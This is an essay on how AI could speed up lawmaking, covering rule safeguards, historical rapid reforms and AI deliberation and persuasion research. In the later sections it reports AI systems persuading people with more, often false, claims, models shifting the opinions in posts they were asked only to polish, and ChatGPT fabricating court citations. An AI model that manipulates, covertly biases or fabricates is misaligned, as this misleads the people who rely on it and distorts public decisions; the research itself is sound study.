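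### Testing the safeguards

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. If AI helps to write a rule quickly, the rule could lapse after a year unless legislators vote to keep it. This would limit the harm from a mistake, but people would find it harder to plan, and tired legislators might renew rules without reading them. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date and in 2006 made 14 of them permanent. Expiry dates would probably work better if the responsible agency had to publish what a rule had done before legislators voted on renewing it, including how many people had successfully appealed.

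Notice periods give people time to learn about a new law and adjust to it. Most American federal rules can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication. But a fixed period doesn't suit every change. A month is too short for a landlord who has to rewire a block of flats, and too long when AI agents are attacking hospitals. Legislators could base the period on how long people need to comply, and let emergency rules start at once if they expire within weeks. They could also let benefit increases take effect immediately, because few people need time to prepare for them.

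Requiring humans to enact every rule is a safeguard only if the law also limits the number of rules to what officials can read. Porto Alegre's councillors could easily read their ordinance because there was only one. But suppose an AI system drafts 200 rules a week, and two officials, each working 40 hours, divide them up for approval. They have 24 minutes for each rule if they do nothing else. Reading one properly might take three hours, in which case they could read only 26 a week.

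An independent AI system could explain each rule in plain language, which would help meet Fuller's demand for clarity. But an explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong. An agency could test an explanation by showing it to fifty claimants, asking each to predict the payment in twenty invented cases, and comparing their answers with what the benefits system would actually pay. If they mostly guess wrong, either the explanation is poor or the rule is too complicated to explain. The government should also have to honour its explanations, so that nobody loses money by following one.

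The last safeguard is an appeal to a person. Hartzog and Silbey cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a government system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud and left them without recourse. An appeal helps only if the person hearing it has the authority to overrule the system and enough skill to see when it is wrong. Officials may lose that skill if they stop deciding cases themselves.

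That person also needs time, and AI could make time scarcer. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, shares Hammond's worry that cheap AI legal help will flood the courts. Suppose a tribunal can hear 1,000 appeals a month and receives 900. If AI helps people file 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a month, and after a year a new appellant waits six months. Many of the extra appeals may be justified, so making it harder to appeal would be the wrong response. Arbel warns that courts have coped with heavy caseloads before by limiting people's rights, and he wants them to use AI to handle more cases instead.

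Better tools may not shorten the queue of appeals if both sides have them. As the newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out, winning a case often depends on being better than the other side, so both may produce more arguments. A tribunal could save more time by treating appeals as evidence of errors that affect many cases. If 50 people win because of the same error, the agency should have to correct every similar case, including those of people who never appealed.

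### What can go faster

AI could shorten many steps in lawmaking without taking anything from the public. It can search old statutes for conflicts, turn a policy into a first draft, calculate how the draft would affect thousands of hypothetical households, and sort 100,000 public comments so that officials don't miss a good objection among copies of the same letter. Officials still have to check the results, but nobody outside the office would have used most of the time saved.

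Other steps take time because people have work to do during them. A charity has to ask its members how a proposed rule would affect them before it can comment. A small employer has to find out about the rule and change her payroll. Some effects also take time to appear, so a government that wants to know whether a new reading programme helps children has to wait for them to learn to read.

The following timetable uses invented numbers for a fairly ordinary regulation:

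| Step | Months now | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | 10 | 1 |
| Checking against other laws and testing on sample cases | 4 | 1 |
| Public comment | 2 | 2 |
| Reading the comments and revising | 5 | 1 |
| Notice before the rule takes effect | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 8 |

The agency finishes in eight months instead of 24 without shortening the public's time to object and prepare. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of tasks AI can do would double twice while people waited for the rule, instead of six times. But the public's part takes five of the 24 months, so even if AI did everything else instantly, the process could become at most 4.8 times as fast (24 ÷ 5). Any further gain would require giving people less time to object and prepare.

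This limit applies to each new rule, but a rule can allow quick adjustments. In the benefits example, parliament could set the formula once a year and keep the earnings limit between £110 and £130. The AI system could raise the earnings limit within that range at any time, but lower it only once a quarter, with six weeks' notice. If rents jumped, families would still get help within days, and the cleaner could agree her shifts three weeks ahead knowing her benefit wouldn't fall below what she had planned for.

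## What past rapid reforms did to people's lives

Governments have sometimes changed major institutions within a few years. French armies replaced the laws of western Germany in the 1790s, the US Congress rebuilt the country's banking system in 1933, and post-communist governments gave away or sold most of their industry in the 1990s. In industrial Britain, by contrast, factories changed working life while Parliament took decades to respond. Researchers have tried to measure how these four episodes affected people's lives, but they disagree about each one.

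### French law in German towns

Before the French came, guilds decided who could work in most German trades, and nobles often had their own courts and paid no tax. In Cologne and Aachen, guild rules had delayed the use of spinning machines. The French controlled the Rhineland by 1795, and within about three years they had abolished its guilds and the lords' feudal rights. A civil code that treated everyone as equal before the law soon followed.

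The French chose territories for military and ideological reasons, not because their economies looked promising, so the occupation is a rough experiment. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) compares 19 German territories, eight of which the French had ruled for between three and 19 years. It uses the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000 as a stand-in for income. West of the Elbe, that share rose from 15% in 1850 to 44% in 1900 in the French-ruled territories, and from 12% to 36% in the others.

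In their main estimate, each year of French rule is associated with 0.63 percentage points more urbanisation by 1900, or about 12 points for the Rhineland's 19 years. A rough 95% range for the Rhineland figure is −3 to 27 points. The authors say it is fairly clear that the reforms did no lasting economic harm, but that the gains are statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The gains appeared only after everyone who was an adult in 1795 had died. The authors also point out that the French imposed the reforms by force and that the occupation caused great suffering, so faster growth wouldn't prove that people were better off.

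To link French rule to reform, the study averaged the number of years that four reforms had been in force in each territory: a civil code, the end of serfdom, the right of peasants to buy out their lords, and the end of guilds. By 1850, these had been in force in Brunswick for 6, 26, 25 and 7 years, an average of 16. In *The French revolution and German industrialization*, Kopsidis and Bromley (2016) left out the end of serfdom, which they say had practically vanished already, and changed 31 of the 57 remaining dates.

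| Average years of reform by 1850 | Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues | Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| French-ruled territories | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Other territories west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Other territories east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

Most of the head start that the French supposedly gave their territories disappears with the new dates. Some of the changes are matters of judgment, though. The first study dates Bavaria's civil code to 1900, when Germany adopted a national one. Kopsidis and Bromley choose 1818, when Bavaria got a constitution that limited noble privilege.

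Kopsidis and Bromley credit coal instead. Miners did not reach the deep seams that steelmaking needed until after 1830, and they had English help. Two of the three territories that became major producers had been under French rule. The original study's estimate was similar but less certain when it left out the Ruhr coalfield. Kopsidis and Bromley also argue that French rule was too brief to matter. They write that only 5% of Germans lived under it for more than six years, but the populations in their own table imply about 14%.

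Edwards (2021) raises the most damaging objection in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, using more detailed data on Prussian counties. Of the 238 counties under French control, 204 were in the west, where rural industry was already widespread and landlords were weaker. Lecce and Ogliari (2019), in *Institutional Transplant and Cultural Proximity*, had found that French reforms worked better in counties whose religion was closer to France's. Once Edwards allowed for existing regional differences, he found no benefit from French rule and no effect of culture. He accepts that the reforms may have helped the Rhineland a little, since it kept the civil code throughout the century.

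Researchers still disagree about the economic effects of the reforms France imposed in Germany. *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* reports more than twice as many patents per person in the counties the French held longest as in those they never occupied. That result is only as convincing as its adjustment for the Rhineland's head start. The German evidence is enough to reject the claim that radical, imposed reform always ruins an economy, but too weak to show that it makes people richer.

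### The hundred days

When Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, about a quarter of American workers had no job and banks across the country had closed. Congress passed 15 major laws by the middle of June, and Hammond wants it to work at that pace again on AI. The first of these laws let the government reopen sound banks. Congress passed it on the day it received the bill, and few members had read it.

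That law worked very well. Within two weeks, people had put back more than half of the cash they had hoarded. The drafting was less hasty than the vote, because officials from the previous administration had already prepared much of the plan. In June, Congress added federal deposit insurance. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, after thousands of bank failures the year before, although many of the weakest banks had already closed. Deposit insurance still exists, and so do the rules passed that spring requiring companies to tell investors the truth when they sell shares.

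The National Industrial Recovery Act went badly. It let each industry write a code on prices, wages and output, which the president then made binding. Officials approved more than 500 codes in under two years. In 1934, government lawyers preparing for the Supreme Court discovered that they had been enforcing a clause of the oil code that an amendment had accidentally deleted about a year earlier. Neither the oil producers nor the lower courts had noticed. Congress responded in 1935 by creating the Federal Register, a daily publication in which new federal rules have to appear.

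The Supreme Court struck down the industrial codes in May 1935 and the tax that paid for Roosevelt's farm programme in January 1936. Congress kept the parts it wanted by giving workers the right to organise in a separate law in 1935 and finding another way to pay farmers.

Economists still disagree about whether the New Deal sped up the recovery. Unemployment fell from about 25% in 1933 to 14% in 1937, or to about 9% if people on government work schemes count as employed. Cole and Ohanian argued in 2004 that the industrial codes prolonged the Depression by keeping prices and wages too high. Eggertsson replied in 2012 that the codes helped, because falling prices were the main problem. The evidence on relief payments is stronger. In a 2007 study of more than a hundred cities, Fishback, Haines and Kantor found that infant deaths and suicides fell where relief spending rose.

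Many poor people got little or nothing. The farm law paid landowners to plant less cotton, and many of them kept the money and evicted their tenant farmers. The old-age pensions Congress created in 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, who included nearly two thirds of Black workers. Historians dispute whether southern congressmen intended this or officials just thought the payroll tax would be too hard to collect from such jobs. Speed wasn't the only cause, since the pension bill took months to pass. The workers it left out had little say in Congress, and most of them weren't covered until the 1950s.

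### After communism

The strongest warning against rapid reform comes from the former communist countries. King and Stuckler (2007), in *Mass Privatization and the Post-communist Mortality Crisis*, describe falls in life expectancy of up to six years in countries from Estonia to Ukraine. People died of heart disease, alcohol poisoning, murder and suicide.

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, placed particular blame on mass privatisation, which they defined as moving at least a quarter of large state firms into private hands within two years through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Among working-age men from 1989 to 2002, such programmes were associated with a 12.8% rise in death rates (95% confidence interval 7.9% to 17.7%), after adjusting for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and each country's starting conditions.

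Mass privatisation's effect on deaths was weaker where more people belonged to a club, church, union or other organisation. Where over 45% did, the estimated rise in deaths was 3.4% and could easily have been zero. The researchers suggest that job losses explain part of the effect, because male unemployment rose by more than half under mass privatisation. Many state employers had also provided health and social care (Medical Xpress, 2009), so men who lost their jobs could also lose access to that care.

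Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010) reanalysed the same data in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* and reached the opposite conclusion. They found problems in the figures, and the link between privatisation and deaths no longer held under what they considered more plausible assumptions about how long the effects would take to appear. The link is also hard to reconcile with the timing in Russia, where deaths began to rise before most firms were privatised and fell again after 1994 although the firms stayed private. Other researchers attribute much of Russia's mortality crisis to the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol.

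In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, the economist John Earle tested the explanation that blames lost jobs. He and two colleagues had followed nearly every manufacturing firm left over from socialism in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, some for as long as 20 years. Firms that passed to domestic owners employed about as many people as similar firms that stayed with the state. Firms bought by foreigners usually grew, often by 10% to 30%.

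This makes mass layoffs an unlikely explanation, but new owners could also harm health in other ways, such as by closing a clinic. Earle accepts that privatisation might have caused deaths by some means other than layoffs, and asks for data on individuals instead of whole countries. Azarova and colleagues supplied some in 2017. They asked families in Russian one-industry towns about their relatives, and found higher death rates among working-age men in the towns that had privatised fast. It is therefore plausible that mass privatisation raised death rates in Russia, but the 12.8% estimate is much less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

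Most countries also reformed quickly in some areas and slowly in others, so it is misleading to call some countries fast and others gradual. Poland freed most prices and opened its borders to trade on 1 January 1990, two years before Russia, but sold its large firms slowly. Estonia did almost everything quickly. It introduced its own currency in 1992, removed nearly all tariffs and sold most large firms by tender to investors who had to show they had money and a business plan. Russia used vouchers to privatise about 15,000 firms in under two years, mostly to their own managers and workers. In 1995 and 1996 it then let a few bankers take over some of its best oil and metal companies cheaply.

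Polish output was back at its 1989 level by about 1996, while Russian output fell by roughly 40% between 1990 and 1998. Men's life expectancy dipped only briefly in Poland. Estonia's reforms succeeded, but men's life expectancy there fell sharply until 1994 before recovering. About a third of Estonia's residents, mostly Russian speakers, also had no citizenship at first and couldn't vote in the 1992 national election.

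Delay didn't protect people either. Ukraine put off serious reform until late 1994, had hyperinflation in the meantime, and lost more than half its output over the decade. Supporters of gradual reform usually point to China, which kept its planned economy running while markets grew beside it. Russia probably couldn't have followed the same path, because most Chinese people were poor farmers when reform began and China's Communist Party never lost control.

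### Industrial Britain

Britain is the closest precedent for the pacing problem because the technology changed first and the law lagged behind. In the other three cases, governments changed the law deliberately.

The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. If both stood at 100 in 1780, output reached 277 by 1900 and wages 250. Wages had almost caught up with output, but anyone who started work in 1780 had probably died by then.

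Allen thinks wages lagged because the new machines made capital scarce and profitable, so owners took most of the gains until they had built up enough capital. Gregory Clark uses different prices and finds that workers gained earlier. Humphries and Weisdorf argued in 2019 that daily wages are a misleading measure because people began working more days a year. Their yearly income figures look better than Allen's, but a family that earned more by giving up days off gained less than those figures suggest.

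Death rates support the more pessimistic view of the cities. Szreter and Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. People kept moving to these cities for work faster than the cities built drains.

Parliament passed its first law on conditions in cotton mills in 1802 and left local magistrates to enforce it, which they rarely did. It didn't appoint professional factory inspectors until 1833, and then only four for the whole country. Women and teenagers in textile mills got a ten-hour day in 1847. An 1848 law let most towns improve their water and sewers but didn't require it, and Parliament didn't impose firm duties on towns across the country until the 1870s.

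Parliament could act quickly when employers wanted something. In 1799 it banned workers from combining to seek higher wages, and the bill became law in less than a month. Mill workers had no vote, and most working men in the towns didn't get one until 1867. Much of the seventy-year delay in British law happened because the workers asking for change had little political power, not because careful lawmaking takes that long.

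### What went with better outcomes

The four cases give little support to the idea that speed alone decides whether reform helps people. Deposit insurance and the Russian giveaway both happened fast, and British mill towns suffered for decades under laws that hardly changed. Whether a government can undo a reform seems to matter more. The American government could have closed the reopened banks again within a week, but once Russia's bankers owned the oil companies, they had the money to defend their ownership.

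The best evidence is for protecting people who lose from a change. The study of relief spending compared cities in the same country during the same years, so it avoids many of the differences that spoil comparisons between Poland and Russia. Poland also softened its reforms with unemployment benefits and generous early pensions. The finding about clubs and churches supports protection too, but it has all the problems of the privatisation study, and countries with many such groups differ in other ways.

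Working courts probably helped. American judges struck down the industrial codes but left deposit insurance alone, and the commercial courts the French set up in the Rhineland outlived the occupation. In Russia, small shareholders who lost out to managers had little hope of winning a case. But places with good courts also tended to be richer and to trade more with their neighbours before the reforms. Nobody has separated the effect of courts from the effects of wealth and trade, the same difficulty Edwards found in the German data.

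The evidence on whether having a model to copy helps is mixed. Estonia borrowed heavily from German law, and the American rules on selling shares drew on a British statute. But the industrial codes were also based on a model, the board that ran American industry in the First World War, and it was poorly suited to peacetime.

The effect of outside support is even harder to judge. Foreign governments cancelled about half of what Poland owed them, and the hope of joining the European Union gave Polish and Estonian politicians a reason to keep their reforms going. Russia got loans but had no prospect of joining. Western countries tended to help the countries that were already most likely to succeed, so the help may look more effective than it was.

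The cases seem to offer mixed evidence on whether people should be able to reverse a reform. The French reforms lasted in the Rhineland, where a new elite wanted to keep them. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned and cancelled most of them. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues suggest that radical reforms may work better because they break the old elite's power and make reversal impossible, but admit that they have no evidence for this. The New Deal and Poland seem to favour keeping reforms open to change. The New Deal's worst law lasted less than two years. Polish voters voted out the reformers in 1993, and the new government kept the market economy but raised pensions and slowed privatisation.

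These findings are compatible if a reform takes away an elite's power to block change without giving another elite the same power. A guild master shouldn't be able to regain his monopoly simply because he wants it back, but a town whose new commercial code is ruining honest traders needs to be able to amend it, and needs officials who will listen when the traders complain. Russia took away the old elite's power but gave it to a new one, because the people who gained most from privatisation were soon helping to choose the government.

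### Lessons people draw for AI

In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White conclude that technology succeeds when people build institutions suited to it. They say that industrialisation, electrification and the internet each took decades of deliberate investment in training, law and new ways of taking part in politics, and they want a similar effort for AI. The examples they want to follow include the American Progressive Era, when reformers around 1900 created regulators and a professional civil service, and the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where 44 countries designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

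The Bretton Woods conference lasted three weeks, but British and American officials had been working on drafts for more than two years. Like the bank rescue of 1933, it supports Drexler's advice to prepare agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. But both efforts succeeded, and successes alone can't show how often similar efforts failed. Weyl and colleagues include one mixed case, India's digital identity and payment system. It quickly gave hundreds of millions of people access to banking, but people it failed to recognise could lose food rations or pensions.

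Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, expect AI to magnify the differences between countries' institutions. Their example is the Black Death, which killed 30% to 50% of Europe's people in the 1300s. Workers became scarce and could demand more. Serfdom weakened in western Europe but grew stronger in the east, where lords used their power to hold wages down. Nagar and Eaves think that the faster AI improves and the fewer places have it, the more countries will diverge, so they urge governments to learn what the technology can do and plan for several possible futures. Poland and Russia fit this pattern, since similar shocks had very different results there.

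But the plague made workers scarcer, whereas AI could make human work far less valuable. This weakens every lesson from these cases, because Rhineland merchants, American voters and Polish shipyard workers all had the kind of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear AI will take away. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that British workers shared in the gains of industry only after they organised and won political rights, and that people will have to fight for a share of AI's benefits too.

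These reforms are also an imperfect guide to AI-driven change because people designed and ran them, so even after the hundred days, judges, officials and voters had years to notice mistakes. The Supreme Court struck down the industrial codes in less than two years, but AI systems could write and apply many more rules in that time. The sample is also small, and it leaves out quiet successes and failures because historians study these cases for their dramatic events.

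The British case may be the most misleading one for optimists. Wages there eventually rose faster than output because factories, railways and offices kept needing more workers, and those workers could bargain. If AI did most of both the old work and the new, wages might not catch up even after sixty years.

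## Does AI help citizens decide together, or help others sway them?

Polish voters could correct their country's reforms in 1993 because enough of them wanted similar changes and could vote for them. To steer AI-driven change, people would likewise have to decide what rules they want and get officials to act on that decision. AI can help a group find out what its members agree on, but companies and governments can use very similar AI to change people's minds.

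### A machine for finding agreement

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

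A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. One language model then drafts many statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. Software counts these predicted rankings as votes and sends the top drafts to the group. The members rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, which the group also ranks. Each member then chooses between the first winner and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

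The machine uses a voting rule that prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five members like a compromise that appears in three slightly different wordings. If each member voted only for a favourite, those three might each pick a different wording, and a statement that only the other two members liked would win.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, in which one member acted as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

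The discussions also brought people slightly closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly the effect of one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, groups converged about as much as when the machine's won. Having a mediator may therefore matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

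Minority views were represented fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of members in divided groups, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. A shift from 39% to 51% could decide a referendum, so it matters whether the machine pushed people in that direction. The researchers found no evidence that it did, but they had only a little over a hundred group discussions to check, so they could have missed a small bias.

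### What the experiment left out

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest later work, Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), compared AI with novice human mediators. The AI was clearly better at reducing negative emotion. It also suggested more trade-offs, but the evidence that this led to better deals was weak.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe argues that Habermas himself never wanted discussion to be designed to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives people a secondary role. Members exchange messages only with the machine, never with one another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics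 but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Those relationships could matter a lot in a town where the same people must also settle the next dispute.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that people trust the machine because it seems objective. They suggest that this trust may come from misunderstanding how the machine works, according to *Letter in Science (2025)*, MINT Lab's summary of their argument. Someone chose its training data and voting rule, and other choices might have produced a different statement. But some people distrust AI from the start. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a discussion if they heard that AI would run it.

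The machine's designers accept several of these limits in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They note that the machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may get a well-written but misinformed statement. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Their votes would then count for less, even though the software gave every ballot equal weight.

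The experiments also used groups of about five people at most. With a thousand people, the machine might write a statement so bland that everyone could sign it, or invent opinions that nobody held, and no human could easily check. The designers suggest splitting a thousand residents into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the results in clusters of ten tables, and then combining the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But a concern that came up at only one table would have to survive three rounds of summarising. If each round had an 80% chance of keeping it, it would reach the final statement only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

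### Taiwan's scam advertisements

Taiwan has gone further than most places in connecting this kind of discussion to a law. In early 2024, many online advertisements there used AI-made fakes of well-known people to promote fraudulent investments. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, according to Tang, then the digital minister. On 23 March, 447 people met online in groups of about ten. AI helped run the discussions but didn't propose policies, and an idea advanced only if its supporter persuaded the rest of the group.

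Tang describes the 447 participants as statistically the same as the wider population. That is doubtful, because Participedia, a database of public participation projects, records that 12 of the 44 groups consisted of people who worked in the digital sector.

The government had a draft of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in May, the legislature passed it in July, and it took effect on 31 July, about four months after the assembly. Taipei Times' *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* reports that large advertising platforms must take down advertisements they know are fraudulent and tell the police who paid for them. In September the digital ministry named four foreign platforms that had to comply, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. The act also covers banks, phone companies and online games, so much of it probably came from officials who had been working on fraud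 since before the assembly.

Tang says that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within twelve months. No independent measurement seems to confirm this, and Tang has an obvious interest in the policy's success. The figure also counts advertisements rather than victims' financial losses, which could be as high as before if the scammers moved to private messages. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026) that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. That number is also hard to interpret, because removals rise both when platforms catch more scams and when scammers post more.

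In December 2025 the legislature toughened the act by cutting the threshold for high-value fraud from NT$5 million to NT$1 million (about US$32,000), Taipei Times (2025) reported. Legislators evidently still thought fraud was a serious problem. But the amendment is a good sign for steering, because they revised a law they had passed quickly, and did so within eighteen months.

### Consultations in California and London

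California has used AI mainly to analyse what people write. Its Engaged California programme asked residents how AI was affecting their work, in a questionnaire that ran from 7 May to 2 July 2026. Smaller groups, chosen to reflect the state's workforce, then began discussing the ideas live. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom promised a final report in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). According to Government Technology, a language model helps sort the comments into themes and lets officials ask questions about them in plain language.

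Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that at least 2,700 people took part. That is fewer than one in 10,000 residents, and they chose to take part, so officials can learn from their answers what problems exist but not how common those problems are. California's Office of Data and Innovation explains in *California wants to hear from you* that an executive order tells state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable". An agency that ignored the findings could easily say that using them wasn't practicable.

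In the first phase of a trial in the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents answered a question about a more local issue, adult social care, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. The council runs the service and has to face those residents at the next election, so it may find them harder to ignore than a state agency would.

### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence of AI's power to sway people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

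The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later returned after training against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
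|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

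In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

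The participants were also paid volunteers, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a political chatbot that much attention. But a campaign that could reach people through an assistant they already use every day wouldn't have to persuade them to start talking, and it could repeat the message before the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

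### More claims, and more false ones

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had lied to them had almost no relation to how many of that partner's claims were false.

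An AI that makes more claims than a person would therefore spread more falsehoods, even if it were equally accurate. If 90% of claims are true, about one in a set of 12 would be false, compared with about four in a set of 37.

Accuracy may also fall when developers try to make AI more persuasive. In a 2025 study in *Science* with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One likely reason is that a model made to supply more facts runs out of accurate ones. But persuasive models don't have to be inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

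### Small edits to millions of posts

AI can also influence people who aren't talking to it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions in the posts, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so switching to a rival's editing tool might not avoid the shift.

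The researchers then built a mathematical model of a social network in which AI edits every post before others read it. In its simplest version, each edit moves a post a fixed fraction of the way towards the AI's position. People update their views by averaging what they read with their initial opinion.

Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, the AI's position is 80, and each edit closes a tenth of the gap. A post written at 50 then reads as 53. Readers move towards it and write new posts from there, which the AI pushes further. If people give their starting opinion a weight of only 20%, opinion eventually settles at about 58.6, so a 3-point edit has led to a shift of nearly 9 points. If they give it half the weight, the shift is only 2.7 points, slightly less than the edit. These numbers are invented, and the danger depends heavily on how stubborn people are, which varies by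 topic. Views on Brexit, for instance, didn't move in the British assembly.

A platform can also cause such a bias through the instructions it gives its AI. The social network X has a feature that asks Grok, its AI model, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Grok supplied supporting context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice posts. They traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions, which they could do only because X had published how the feature works.

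### When everyone can write a good letter

Governments have received fake public comments for years, and producing them doesn't require advanced AI. When the US communications regulator proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student submitted using simple software.

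Language models make fake public comments harder to spot because each one can be worded differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early model to send 1,001 comments about a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who tried to pick them out did no better than chance. Weiss told officials what he had done so that they could disregard the fake comments.

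The air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area faced a larger campaign in 2025, while considering rules to move homes away from gas heaters. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through an AI-powered platform, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2026. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they hadn't written anything. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Nobody can say whether the comments changed the result, and many of the senders may have been sincere, since people can use AI to write letters they agree with.

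American agencies must respond to important comments, which in principle protects them against such floods, because repeating a good objection 20,000 times doesn't make it stronger. But that board included local politicians, who might reasonably take 20,000 emails as a warning about the next election.

Courts have had more trouble with false filings than with long ones. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed several hundred court decisions worldwide involving similar fabrications. Some judges now require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. The federal appeals court in New Orleans dropped a proposal for such a rule in 2024, but lawyers there are still responsible for their filings under the ordinary rules. England's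 High Court warned in 2025 that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings.

Such penalties discourage false filings but don't reduce the number of genuine ones. America's National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, capped grant applications at six a year per lead scientist from September 2025, after one scientist submitted more than 40 in a single round. Grant applicants already have to give their names, but a similar cap on public comments would require everyone to prove who they are, which could keep a worker from complaining about her employer.

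### Who sets the aim

The evidence for mediation and the evidence for manipulation are compatible, because a system that can predict which words a group will accept can be used either to represent the group's views or to steer them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which it talked people into them.

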